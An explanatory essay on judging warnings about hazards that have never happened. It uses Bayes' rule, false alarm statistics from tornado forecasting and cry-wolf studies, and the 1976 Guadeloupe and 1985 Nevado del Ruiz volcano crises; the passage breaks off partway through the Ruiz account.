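# How much to believe an expert's warning about a hazard that has never happened

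## How a warning changes a belief

Most of the hazards that experts warn about have happened before, such as storms, volcanic eruptions and epidemics. Meteorologists have issued tornado warnings for decades, so anyone with the records can count how many were followed by a tornado. Other warnings concern hazards that have never happened. Critics of particle colliders have feared that an experiment could destroy the Earth, biologists have warned about "mirror" bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and AI researchers have warned of a catastrophe caused by AI systems. Nobody can count how often such warnings come true, but people still have to decide how much to believe them and what to do.

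Here, a hazard is the harmful event that a warning is about. A warning, or alarm, is a public statement that the hazard is likely enough to justify precautions, whatever probability the speaker has in mind. A listener who can supply three numbers can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much a warning should change their belief. When the hazard has never happened, most of the difficulty is in supplying those numbers.

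### Prior, likelihood ratio and track record

One of the numbers is the prior, the probability the listener gave the hazard before hearing the warning. The other two describe the warner: how probable the warning was if the hazard is real, and how probable it was if the hazard is not. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then connects the old belief to the new one, most simply in the odds form that Matthews (2025), in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance*, uses:

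odds after the warning = likelihood ratio × odds before the warning

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose a listener thinks a hazard has a 1% chance of being real, and an expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a warning raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%. The listener should take the hazard far more seriously than before but still think it improbable. Many people would give a much higher probability, because they hear that the expert catches 80% of real hazards and forget how improbable the hazard was to begin with, an error statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Matthews illustrates it with breast cancer screening, which detects about 85% of cancers and wrongly flags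 about 10% of healthy women. The likelihood ratio is 8.5, but because only about 0.5% of the women screened have cancer, a positive result raises the probability to just 4%.

An expert's silence is also evidence. If the same expert had looked into the matter and given no warning, the ratio would have been 20/90, and the listener's belief should have dropped to about 0.2%. Ratios from independent sources can be multiplied, which is why follow-up tests are so useful in medicine. A second expert with a ratio of 8 would raise the listener's belief from 7.5% to about 39%, but only if that expert had reached the conclusion independently. If the same paper convinced both experts, their warnings should count as closer to one piece of evidence than two.

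All this assumes that the listener knows the 80% and the 10%. Suppose the listener thinks there is an even chance that the expert warns half the time whether or not the hazard is real. The probability of a warning is then the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%, if the hazard is real, and the average of 10% and 50%, or 30%, if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.2, and the belief rises only to about 2.1%.

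If the listener thinks the expert is equally likely to be discerning or indiscriminate, the warning loses about four fifths of its effect, because indiscriminate experts warn more often. At a prior of 1%, a discerning expert would warn on about 11% of occasions and an indiscriminate one on 50%. Hearing a warning should therefore raise the listener's probability that the expert is indiscriminate from 50% to about 82%.

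A track record (a warner's past forecasts compared with what happened) can remove that doubt by supplying the likelihood ratio, even if it contains no information about the hazard now in question. In this example, the ratio makes the difference between 2.1% and 7.5%.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Forecasters have argued about how to score such records since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of tornado predictions for the country east of the Rocky Mountains. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, sets out the results:

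| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The 72 false alarms can be expressed as two different fractions. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed, which was 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which the forecaster warned anyway, which was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Even specialists mix up the names, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses "false alarm rate" for the ratio. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate, which is the share of real events that the forecaster warned of, divided by the false alarm rate. Finley's hit rate was 28 out of 51, or 55%, so his likelihood ratio was 55 divided by 2.6, or about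 21.

Finley therefore gave better warnings than the invented expert with a ratio of 8, although nearly three in four of his tornado warnings were wrong. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, calculate that his 28 correct warnings were about 15 times as many as he could have expected by luck. Critics in 1884 pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, against Finley's 96.6%. But it would also have missed all 51 tornadoes, and Ebert and Milne take the episode as proof that the percentage of correct forecasts is a bad measure of skill for rare events.

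Rarity drives up the false alarm ratio. Suppose the invented expert faces 10,000 occasions, each with a 1% chance that the hazard is real. The hazard is real on 100 of them, and the expert warns on 80. It is absent on the other 9,900, and the expert warns on 990. So 990 of the 1,070 warnings, or 92.5%, are false. The remaining 7.5% are correct, which matches the belief that Bayes' rule gave earlier. A higher hit rate hardly helps. Even if the expert never missed a real hazard, most warnings would be false until the false alarm rate fell to about 1%, the hazard's base rate.

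Matthews applies this to the long search for signs that precede earthquakes. The chance that a major earthquake will strike a given city in a given week is far below 1%. Even a sign that preceded every earthquake would produce mostly false alarms unless its false alarm rate were lower than that chance, and nothing geologists know about rock under stress makes such a low rate plausible. Police in Cardiff had the same problem in 2017 when they ran face-recognition software on football crowds. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software scanned about 170,000 people and flagged 2,470, of whom 2,297 were the wrong people. The false alarm ratio was 93%, although the false alarm rate was little more than 1%.

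So a string of false alarms is fairly weak evidence against someone who warns of rare events. To judge them, a listener also needs to know how often they gave no warning and nothing happened, and few people keep count of that.

### When a small probability is enough

A belief of 7.5%, or even 2.1%, may be enough to act on. Weather forecasters have a simple model for this, and Richardson derives its central rule in *Predictability and economic value*. A precaution costs C whether or not the event occurs. Without the precaution, the event causes a loss L, so if its probability is p, the average loss is pL. The precaution therefore pays when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. That fraction is the action threshold. Studies that Richardson collects put it at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

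Suppose people with these thresholds hear the invented expert's warning. At the prior of 1%, none of them should act. If the warning raises their estimate to 7.5%, the raisin grower and the orchard owners should protect themselves, but the road authority should not. If they suspect that the expert warns indiscriminately, their estimate rises by only about one percentage point, to 2.1%, and only the orchard owners with the lowest thresholds should act.

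More generally, a warning changes what a listener ought to do only if the listener's threshold lies between the old belief and the new one. If the precaution costs so little, or the loss would be so great, that the threshold is below the prior, the listener should have taken the precaution before the warning. For a catastrophe, L can be so large that C/L falls below any prior, and the rule then justifies almost every precaution against almost every conceivable disaster, even without a warning. Richardson acknowledges that the model puts a number on every consequence and assumes a user who cares only about average expense in the long run. The model also assumes that the precaution works and creates no dangers of its own. These assumptions suit a road authority that faces fifty frosty nights a winter much better than a society deciding once about a hazard it has never met.

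Warners have thresholds as well, and they may differ from the audience's. Roulston and Smith calculate one for the boy in Aesop's fable. Answering an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. The three sheep at risk are worth $200 each, or $600 in total. To keep the village's expected costs down, the boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as 90% of his alarms could be false even if he makes no mistakes. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. CAWCR applies similar reasoning to fog at airports, where a missed event costs so much that forecasters may be right to predict fog more often than it occurs.

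If false alarms make people less willing to respond to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect), a warner has a reason to wait for stronger evidence. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who respond rises in step with the probability at which the warner speaks up. For a cheap precaution, the best probability at which to warn is then about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. Two honest forecasters with identical evidence might therefore use thresholds of 10% and 58%, and a listener who hears only "danger" cannot tell which threshold was used, though it may help to know what the warner risked by speaking up. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters state the probability and let each user apply their own threshold.

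### When there is no record

For an unprecedented hazard, a listener cannot get any of the three numbers by counting, because there is no base rate to use as a prior and nobody has scored the warner on hazards of this kind. People may also disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a substitute base rate. In an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, Cooke reports that risk scholars generally tend to treat some uncertainty as too extreme to quantify in practice. A listener who agrees still has to decide whether to take the precaution, and in doing so acts as if the probability were above or below some threshold.

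A listener can use the hazard's clean record to put a ceiling on its probability. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is at most 3/n. This is because an event with chance p per trial has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of not occurring in n trials, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for any series of more than 30 patients. Eighty years without the event are therefore compatible with an annual chance as high as 3.75%.

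Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives a single estimate of the chance of an event on the next trial. After s events in n trials, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If no event has occurred, it is 1/(n + 2), or about 1.2% after eighty years.

Both rules require independent trials with the same chance of disaster in each. If engineers rebuilt a technology five years ago, eighty years without a disaster include only five trials of the present version. For something that nobody has yet built, n is zero. The rule of three would then require dividing by zero, and Laplace's formula gives one half, which reflects only his starting assumption that every value of the unknown chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. And if a hazard would leave no survivors, anyone who inspects the record will find no such disaster in it, however high the chance was.

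The starting assumption matters even when n is not small. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 patients out of every 10,000. A new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%. Laplace's rule puts it at 0.6%, four times the old agent's risk. Two other priors that statisticians regard as equally neutral give 0.3% and zero. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what doctors know about the old agent, which serves as their reference class. They centre the prior on 0.15%, allow a 5% chance that the new agent is more than five times as risky as the old, and arrive at 0.02% after the 167 patients without a reaction. A doctor who compared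 the new agent with all newly introduced drugs would start from a different prior, and 167 patients might not be enough to bring the two estimates together.

The same three statisticians had met the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps 1 baby in 250,000. The test was new, and hers was the first positive result in 13,000 babies. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes how they tried to work out the chance that she was ill. If they took the false alarm rate to be 0 in 13,000, as the record showed, the chance was 100%. If they took the ceiling from the rule of three, 3 in 13,000, it was 1.7%.

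To do better, they used their understanding of the test and conversations with its developers to set a prior with an average false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The 13,000 clean results brought the average down to 1 in 14,000. They put that average into Bayes' rule, much as the listener averaged over the two kinds of expert. This gave the positive result a likelihood ratio of about 14,000 and Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Two other priors they tried imply chances of roughly 1% and 11%. Follow-up tests showed she was healthy.

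The longer the test's record of clean results, the more believable a positive result becomes. The same method would have given Casey about a 0.4% chance of being sick after only 100 clean results, and about 29% after 100,000. The hit rate, which is the share of sick babies that the test detects, mattered much less. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 13,000, lowering the hit rate from 100% to 90% reduces Casey's chance only from 4.9% to 4.5%. For an expert, the equivalent of the 13,000 clean tests is every occasion on which they examined a possible hazard and raised no alarm. An expert who has given one warning in a long career has this kind of record, but it counts only if they were really looking for hazards and would have spoken up.

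A listener also cannot escape the uncertainty by choosing cautious numbers. Winkler and colleagues point out that a high estimate of the test's false alarm rate looks conservative but makes Casey's illness seem less likely, which is not cautious from a parent's point of view. Likewise, a listener who makes a conservative estimate of a warner's reliability will think the hazard less likely. Winkler and colleagues advise using everything one knows and not building caution into the inputs at all.

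Casey's parents had a rough figure for how common the disorder was. With an unprecedented hazard, the listener must estimate the starting probability too, and listeners who start with different estimates will still disagree after the warning. If everyone accepts that an expert's likelihood ratio is 8, a listener who began at 0.1% should now be at 0.8%, and one who began at 10% should be at 47%.

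## Tornado warnings and the effect of repeated false alarms

The United States has had enough tornadoes and tornado warnings for researchers to study how false alarms affect the people who receive them. Studies of the cry-wolf effect using casualty figures, surveys and laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results.

### What counts as a false alarm

A tornado watch means that conditions over a wide area favour tornadoes in the next several hours. A tornado warning is more urgent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), a local office of the National Weather Service issues one when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one. People hear of it through sirens, broadcasts and phone alerts, and official advice is to take shelter at once. Until October 2007 the offices warned whole counties, but they now outline a smaller area along the storm's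 likely track. A warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down in that area before the warning expires, and as a false alarm otherwise.

The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* gives the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings as 76% in the 2003 financial year and 77% in 2005. The service now aims for 71% or less. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that it met its false alarm goal in nine of the twelve years to 2022. The ratio has therefore fallen slightly, to about 70%.

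If about 70% of past tornado warnings were false alarms, a resident who hears a new one can put the probability of a tornado somewhere in the warned area at about 30%, without estimating a prior or a likelihood ratio. The chance that the tornado will hit their own house is much lower, because tornadoes are narrow.

The official count gives a forecaster no more credit for a near miss than for a warning when no storm occurs. A near miss might be a tornado that passes just outside the warned area or touches down a few minutes after the warning expires, or a funnel cloud that never reaches the ground. Barnes and colleagues (2007), in *False Alarms and Close Calls*, proposed replacing this all-or-nothing scoring with a continuum that counts close calls separately.

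In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people to describe a false alarm. About 41% described a warning that forecasters had good reason to give but that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them mentioned forecasters lying. About 7% described a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm for tornadoes.

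A forecaster whose false alarms are mostly near misses has been spotting real danger, and deserves more belief than one with the same false alarm ratio who issued warnings when there was no danger nearby.

### Casualties and surveys

Research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no cry-wolf effect. Most people who evacuated needlessly for one hurricane, for example, would leave again for the next. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence of such an effect for tornadoes. They ran a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether, other things being equal, a tornado killed and injured more people in parts of the country with higher false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The effect appeared whichever areas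 and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues surveyed households by telephone after 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, calling an affected county within about a month of each storm to ask what people had done. People were less likely to have taken any protective action in counties where the false alarm ratio had been higher over the previous three years. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%.

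Yet the same people seemed hardly aware of false alarms. About 65% rated their local frequency 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 for "never" to 10, although most of the areas had official false alarm ratios above 50%. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' answers. Those answers also did not predict what people had done when the warning came.

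In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no sign that false alarms discourage people from acting on tornado warnings. Their four surveys covered 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents believed that warnings were more accurate than they are. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. People were more likely to act on a warning if they thought false alarms were common, and also if they thought warnings were accurate, possibly because both groups included many people who follow the weather closely.

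### Why the results differ

A change in behaviour too small for a survey to detect can still greatly affect the number of deaths. Suppose that only people who ignore warnings die in tornadoes, and that 10% of people ignore them. If false alarms raise that share to 12%, deaths will rise by a fifth, an increase well within Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey of self-reported behaviour could easily miss a rise of two percentage points. Lim and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against a collapse in the public's response than against a small decline.

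Fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so estimates of deaths depend on a small number of events. Places with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons, and a regression can adjust only for factors that researchers have measured. Bewley and colleagues found that performance varied widely between local offices, even where tornadoes were about equally common. They could not establish why, but suggested that training, experience and staffing might play a part. An office short of experienced forecasters might issue more false alarms and also write less helpful warnings. More people would then die in its area even if no one there had lost faith in the warnings.

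Trainor and colleagues have the most direct evidence, but it comes from few places. They interviewed 804 people about 17 events, so they had at most 17 county false-alarm ratios to compare. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. In two of the 17 events, the warning was a false alarm, so it counted towards the county's ratio and residents had no tornado to shelter from. A county could therefore have a high ratio and a weak response even if nobody there had learned to distrust warnings. The researchers urged "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

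It is also unclear how residents would learn that their local warnings are often false. After a tornado warning, most people see only their own street, and Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells them whether a tornado touched down elsewhere in the warned area. People may still learn from experience to wait before responding, even if they could not estimate the false alarm rate. Trust may also affect how many false alarms people remember, since those who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer.

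In Carnation, Washington, a siren that should sound only if a dam fails has gone off repeatedly by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real, though she thought waiting was "probably not the right decision". This is a single case, but it is closer to the fable of the boy who cried wolf than most tornado warnings are, because everyone in town can tell when the alarm is false.

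This evidence makes a modest cry-wolf effect plausible for tornado warnings. It does not suggest that people start ignoring warnings after a few false alarms, since for decades most warnings have been false alarms and many people still take shelter.

### Fewer warnings or better ones

Forecasters who worry about false alarms can wait for stronger evidence before they warn, and they seem to have done so after 2011. In May of that year a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely warnings. In the following years the false alarm ratio fell slightly, but more tornadoes struck without warning and people had less time to reach shelter. The National Weather Service has not met its goals for detecting tornadoes or for advance notice since 2011. Bewley and colleagues could not confirm the cause, but they cite Brooks and Correia (2018), *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National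 Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, for the explanation that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings.

Nobody knows whether the public responded better in return, because the Weather Service does not collect data on how people respond. There is reason to doubt that the exchange was worthwhile. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and advance notice had effects of about the same size on casualties, and concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or the reverse. When the service failed to meet its false alarm target in 2005, its parent agency, NOAA, reported that emergency managers and the media found a higher false alarm ratio "tolerable" if it brought longer notice and fewer missed tornadoes.

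*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that tested the same choice. LeClerc (2014) describes the experiment in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting on a night when they froze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the probability of frost was above 20%. Some students received advice from a computer that recommended salting once the probability reached 10%. For others, the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. A comparison group saw a temperature forecast but no advice. The researchers analysed the decisions of 354 students in total.

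The table shows the results for students who received advice. A compliance score of 1.00 means that their decisions agreed with the advice no more often than those of students who never saw it. The cost is the average nightly cost expected from a student's decisions, given the true probabilities.

| Computer advised salting at | False alarms | Frosts missed (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Cost per night |
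|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

Students who got the most false alarms trusted the computer's advice least and made the most expensive decisions. Their decisions cost $44 a night more than those of students whose computer issued warnings only at a 30% chance of frost or higher, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Raising the threshold to 40% reduced false alarms further but brought no further benefit. The computer then missed 11 of the 18 frosts, and students no longer followed its advice, although they said they trusted it as much as ever.

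Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of frost. Seeing it made more difference than changing the threshold. Among students whose computer used the correct threshold of 20%, those who saw the probability made decisions that cost $991 a night, against $1,050 for those who saw only the advice, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. Their compliance was also higher (1.20 against 1.11), as was their trust (2.83 against 2.42), though the difference in trust could be due to chance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability had no statistically significant effect on cost, trust or compliance.

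Roulston and Smith's model implied that a forecaster whose audience is weary of false alarms should wait for stronger evidence before issuing a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment gives little support for that, but it does support Roulston and Smith's other recommendation, to state the probability.

A probability on its own can also mislead people. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile at any probability above 17%, but when the probability was between 17% and 23%, students shown the probability salted less often than students shown only a temperature forecast. They apparently thought a chance of about one in five was too small to act on. Advice alone did not solve the problem, because nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms and students stopped following them after only three nights on average. Students who received both the probability and the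 advice made better decisions than those who received only a temperature forecast.

The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and they saw each morning whether the roads had frozen. People deciding whether to wake their children and go down to a cellar may behave differently. Still, tornado forecasting is moving towards probabilities. Forecasters currently wait for a sighting or a radar signature, but a newer approach uses computer models to estimate where a storm will produce a tornado before either appears. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) reports that its Warn-on-Forecast System, which takes this approach, has given up to two hours' notice, and that the Weather Service began using it as a demonstration in 2025. NOAA also told Bewley and colleagues that it was working to build probabilities into the software that forecasters use to write warnings.

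Giving everyone the same instruction to shelter makes less sense with two hours' notice than with ten minutes. A hospital that needs an hour to move its patients might reasonably start when the probability of a tornado is 5%, while a family with a cellar could wait.

### When the audience has never seen the hazard

Americans receive tornado warnings in a country that has about 1,400 tornadoes a year, and even the students who received the most false alarms saw 18 frosts in 60 nights. But when a hazard has never occurred, no warning of it has come true, so everyone who has warned of it has a false alarm ratio of 100%, or no ratio if the time they named has not yet passed. A listener therefore cannot use the ratio to tell a careful warner from a careless one.

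A correct warning can restore some trust in a forecaster, but people warned about a hazard that has never happened have never seen a correct one. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger for them than researchers have found with tornadoes. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students who first received inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust even when the forecasts improved. None of these studies tested people who had experienced only false alarms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

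A tornado warning states a place and an expiry time, so people can check whether it was a false alarm. Someone who warns that a new technology may one day cause a disaster often gives neither. A warning with no place or time can never be shown to be a false alarm, which protects the warner from embarrassment but also prevents them from building a track record.

Near misses may offer a way around this problem. People who live with storms can understand why a forecaster warned of a tornado that never touched down, because they know what a dangerous sky looks like. When a hazard is unfamiliar, someone who already expects the worst could see almost any incident as a near miss. To earn the same credit as the forecaster, an expert warning of such a hazard would have to say beforehand which events would count as near misses and which would count against the warning.

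The advice to state a probability applies only partly to unprecedented hazards. Weather forecasters can check whether roads freeze on about 20% of the nights to which they give a 20% chance, but nobody can check a probability that way for a hazard that has never happened. Listeners would still learn more from a number than from the word "danger". But if students dismissed a one-in-five chance of frost when salting was worth the money, many people will dismiss a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe. An expert who gives a small probability should therefore also say which precautions it would justify, and why.

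## Two volcano warnings, Guadeloupe in 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz in 1985

An eruption of a volcano that has been quiet for generations is closer to an unprecedented hazard than a tornado is. Scientists know from other volcanoes what an eruption can do, but the people living nearby have never seen one and have few past warnings to judge by. In 1976, officials on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved more than 70,000 people away from such a volcano, and the eruption they feared did not happen. In 1985, officials in Colombia did not evacuate the town of Armero, and a mudflow from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed most of its inhabitants.

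### Guadeloupe, 1975 to 1977

La Soufrière, the volcano on Guadeloupe, last had a major magmatic eruption in about 1530. Magmatic eruptions bring fresh molten rock to the surface and can release avalanches of hot gas and ash. One on nearby Martinique killed about 28,000 people in 1902. Since European settlers arrived on Guadeloupe in 1635, La Soufrière has had only phreatic eruptions, in which heated groundwater turns to steam and blasts out old rock. These mostly endanger people close to the crater.

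*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a dated chronology of the crisis. Earthquakes under the volcano increased from about 15 a month before July 1975 to 607 in March 1976. In November 1975 Michel Feuillard, who ran the local observatory, warned the prefect (the French government's representative) that an eruption might follow, and the prefect asked for an evacuation plan. Haroun Tazieff, who was in charge of volcano observatories at the Institut de Physique du Globe in Paris, visited in March and was reassuring. In May the French president visited and asked for a policy of zero risk.

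The first and largest of 26 explosions came on 8 July. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order, and two days later the prefect asked everyone to return to normal life. Tazieff came back with a team that included Robert Brousse, head of the government's scientific committee. Tazieff maintained that no magma was involved and that there would be signs before any dangerous climax, but others disagreed. He recommended that the prefect consult John Tomblin, a seismologist based in Trinidad, if activity increased, and then left for Ecuador.

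On 10 August, Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which gives a 12.5% chance overall. Two days later, scientists reported that 40% of the latest ash was fresh glass, a sign of new magma near the surface. On 15 August, Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin told officials that the process was irreversible and the area must be evacuated. The prefect agreed. Many people had already left, and the last 40,000 were out by nine that evening, bringing the total to about 73,600. No one was injured, and about 2,000 refused to go. The next day, Brousse predicted a 30-megaton explosion, and the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

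Claude Allègre, the new director of the Paris institute, and Tazieff both arrived at the end of August, and Tazieff contradicted Brousse. Allègre and Tazieff were at the summit on 30 August during the second-largest explosion, which injured Tazieff. The next day he nevertheless announced that people could safely return to work during the day. In mid-September, Allègre and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. The press followed the quarrel closely, and in October the institute dismissed Tazieff as head of its observatories.

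By then the report of fresh glass had proved wrong. The Los Alamos laboratory in the United States found none in the July ash, and on 20 September Allègre told the prefect that there was none. The fragments mistaken for fresh glass were debris from the eruption of 1530. Officials reopened parts of the area in September and more in October. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but judged the remaining risk low enough for people to return. Steam explosions continued until March 1977, but magma never reached the surface.

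Nobody died in the 1976 volcanic crisis in Guadeloupe. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that the evacuation lasted four to six months and that some islanders still consider it unnecessary. The evacuation cost about $342 million, roughly 60% of Guadeloupe's annual economic output.

### Was the evacuation a mistake?

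Tazieff (1979), in *What is to be forecast*, argued that no known volcanic catastrophe had struck at the very start of an eruption, so authorities always had at least a few days to watch before evacuating anyone. In Guadeloupe, the gas vents were cooler than 200°C and their chemistry had not changed for three years. The explosions had thrown out only old rock. Earthquakes 2 to 6 kilometres down showed that the rock there was solid, not molten magma. Tazieff concluded that the eruption was purely phreatic (steam-driven) and posed no danger.

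Some of this evidence was weak. Hincks and colleagues explain that gas measurements from the time are unreliable because the samples reacted in their vials. Chlorine in the hot springs over the next fifteen years suggests that magma had risen to a shallow depth. Today the more widely accepted explanation is a failed magmatic eruption, in which groundwater carried off the heat and gas, although a rival explanation needs no new magma. If the eruption did fail in this way, Tazieff was right about the outcome but wrong about the magma. His opponents were correct that magma was involved, even though their most influential evidence was glass more than four centuries old.

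To find out what the evidence had justified, Hincks and colleagues asked seven volcanologists in 2007 how probable each warning sign would have been if magma was rising, and how probable if it was not. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. The researchers then combined the signs observed in 1976 using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The chance of a magmatic eruption within three months was almost certainly below 1% until early July, about 30% after the first explosion, and about 40% on 31 August. On 31 August there was also a 50% chance of no eruption and a chance of roughly 10% of a phreatic one.

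These figures are rough. Seven experts is close to the minimum for the method, they included the paper's own authors, and they knew how the crisis had ended. The 40% partly reflects the mistaken report of fresh glass. The network also gave a low probability to what happened next, nine more steam explosions by 10 November. It did not account for the eight that had already occurred since July, a weakness that Hincks and colleagues acknowledge. They also say some of their probabilities may be too high.

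A cruder estimate can be made from the volcano's history. It had five known phreatic episodes between 1690 and 1956, and none turned into a magmatic eruption. Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in seven chance, or 14%, that the next episode would, close to Tomblin's 12.5%. The true figure may have been higher, because none of the earlier episodes is known to have followed a year of increasing earthquakes.

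Even the lower estimates of the chance of an eruption could justify an evacuation. The evacuation cost about $4,650 per person. If a magmatic eruption would have killed one in ten of the people who stayed, then at a 40% chance of an eruption, leaving would save about 2,900 lives on average, at about $116,000 each in 1976 money. At a 12.5% chance, it would save 920 lives at about $370,000 each. The cost would have reached several million dollars per life only if the chance was nearer 1%. The prefect could have waited for clearer signs, as Tazieff's argument implied, but waiting would have been cheaper only if the signs came early enough for everyone to escape.

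The evacuation therefore looks like a reasonable decision followed by a good outcome. Calling it a mistake because no magma emerged would be outcome bias, the error of judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it. But some people were wrong to speak with such certainty. Hincks and colleagues also defend the evacuation and find the most definite opinions of the time hard to justify.

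The outcome is some evidence about who was right, but weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who gave a magmatic eruption a 40% chance gave a 60% chance of avoiding one, while someone who gave it 5% gave a 95% chance of avoiding one. The outcome therefore favours the second person over the first by a ratio of only about 1.6, but it favours the second person over the prefect, who gave a quiet outcome a 1 in 10,000 chance, by a ratio of 9,500.

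### Nevado del Ruiz, 1984 to 1985

Armero was a farming town of 29,000 people, built on the deposits of old mudflows. Nevado del Ruiz has an ice cap, and even a small eruption can melt enough ice to send a lahar, a fast flow of mud and rock, down the valleys. A mudflow had crossed the town's site in 1845, killing about 1,000 people. But *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* (National Academies Press) points out that few people recognise a hazard that has not appeared for 140 years. Colombia's civil defence agency prepared a booklet in 1985 that described about a dozen hazards and did not mention volcanoes.

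The American volcanologist Barry Voight describes what happened at Nevado del Ruiz in *Desastres y Sociedad* (Red de Estudios Sociales en Prevención de Desastres en América Latina, 1996). In November 1984, people near the summit felt earthquakes, and climbers noticed more gas than usual. Tomblin, who now worked for the United Nations disaster relief office, inspected the volcano in March 1985. He concluded that such activity typically preceded a major eruption, and recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan.

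Progress was slow. The only seismograph in the region had broken down in February, and the US Geological Survey initially declined to send experts. In June, Colombia's delegate to UNESCO wrote home urging the government to request volcanologists and equipment that the organisation was ready to provide. The letter resurfaced almost two months later, with a covering note that misdescribed it as a proposal to ask UNESCO to stop the volcano's reactivation.

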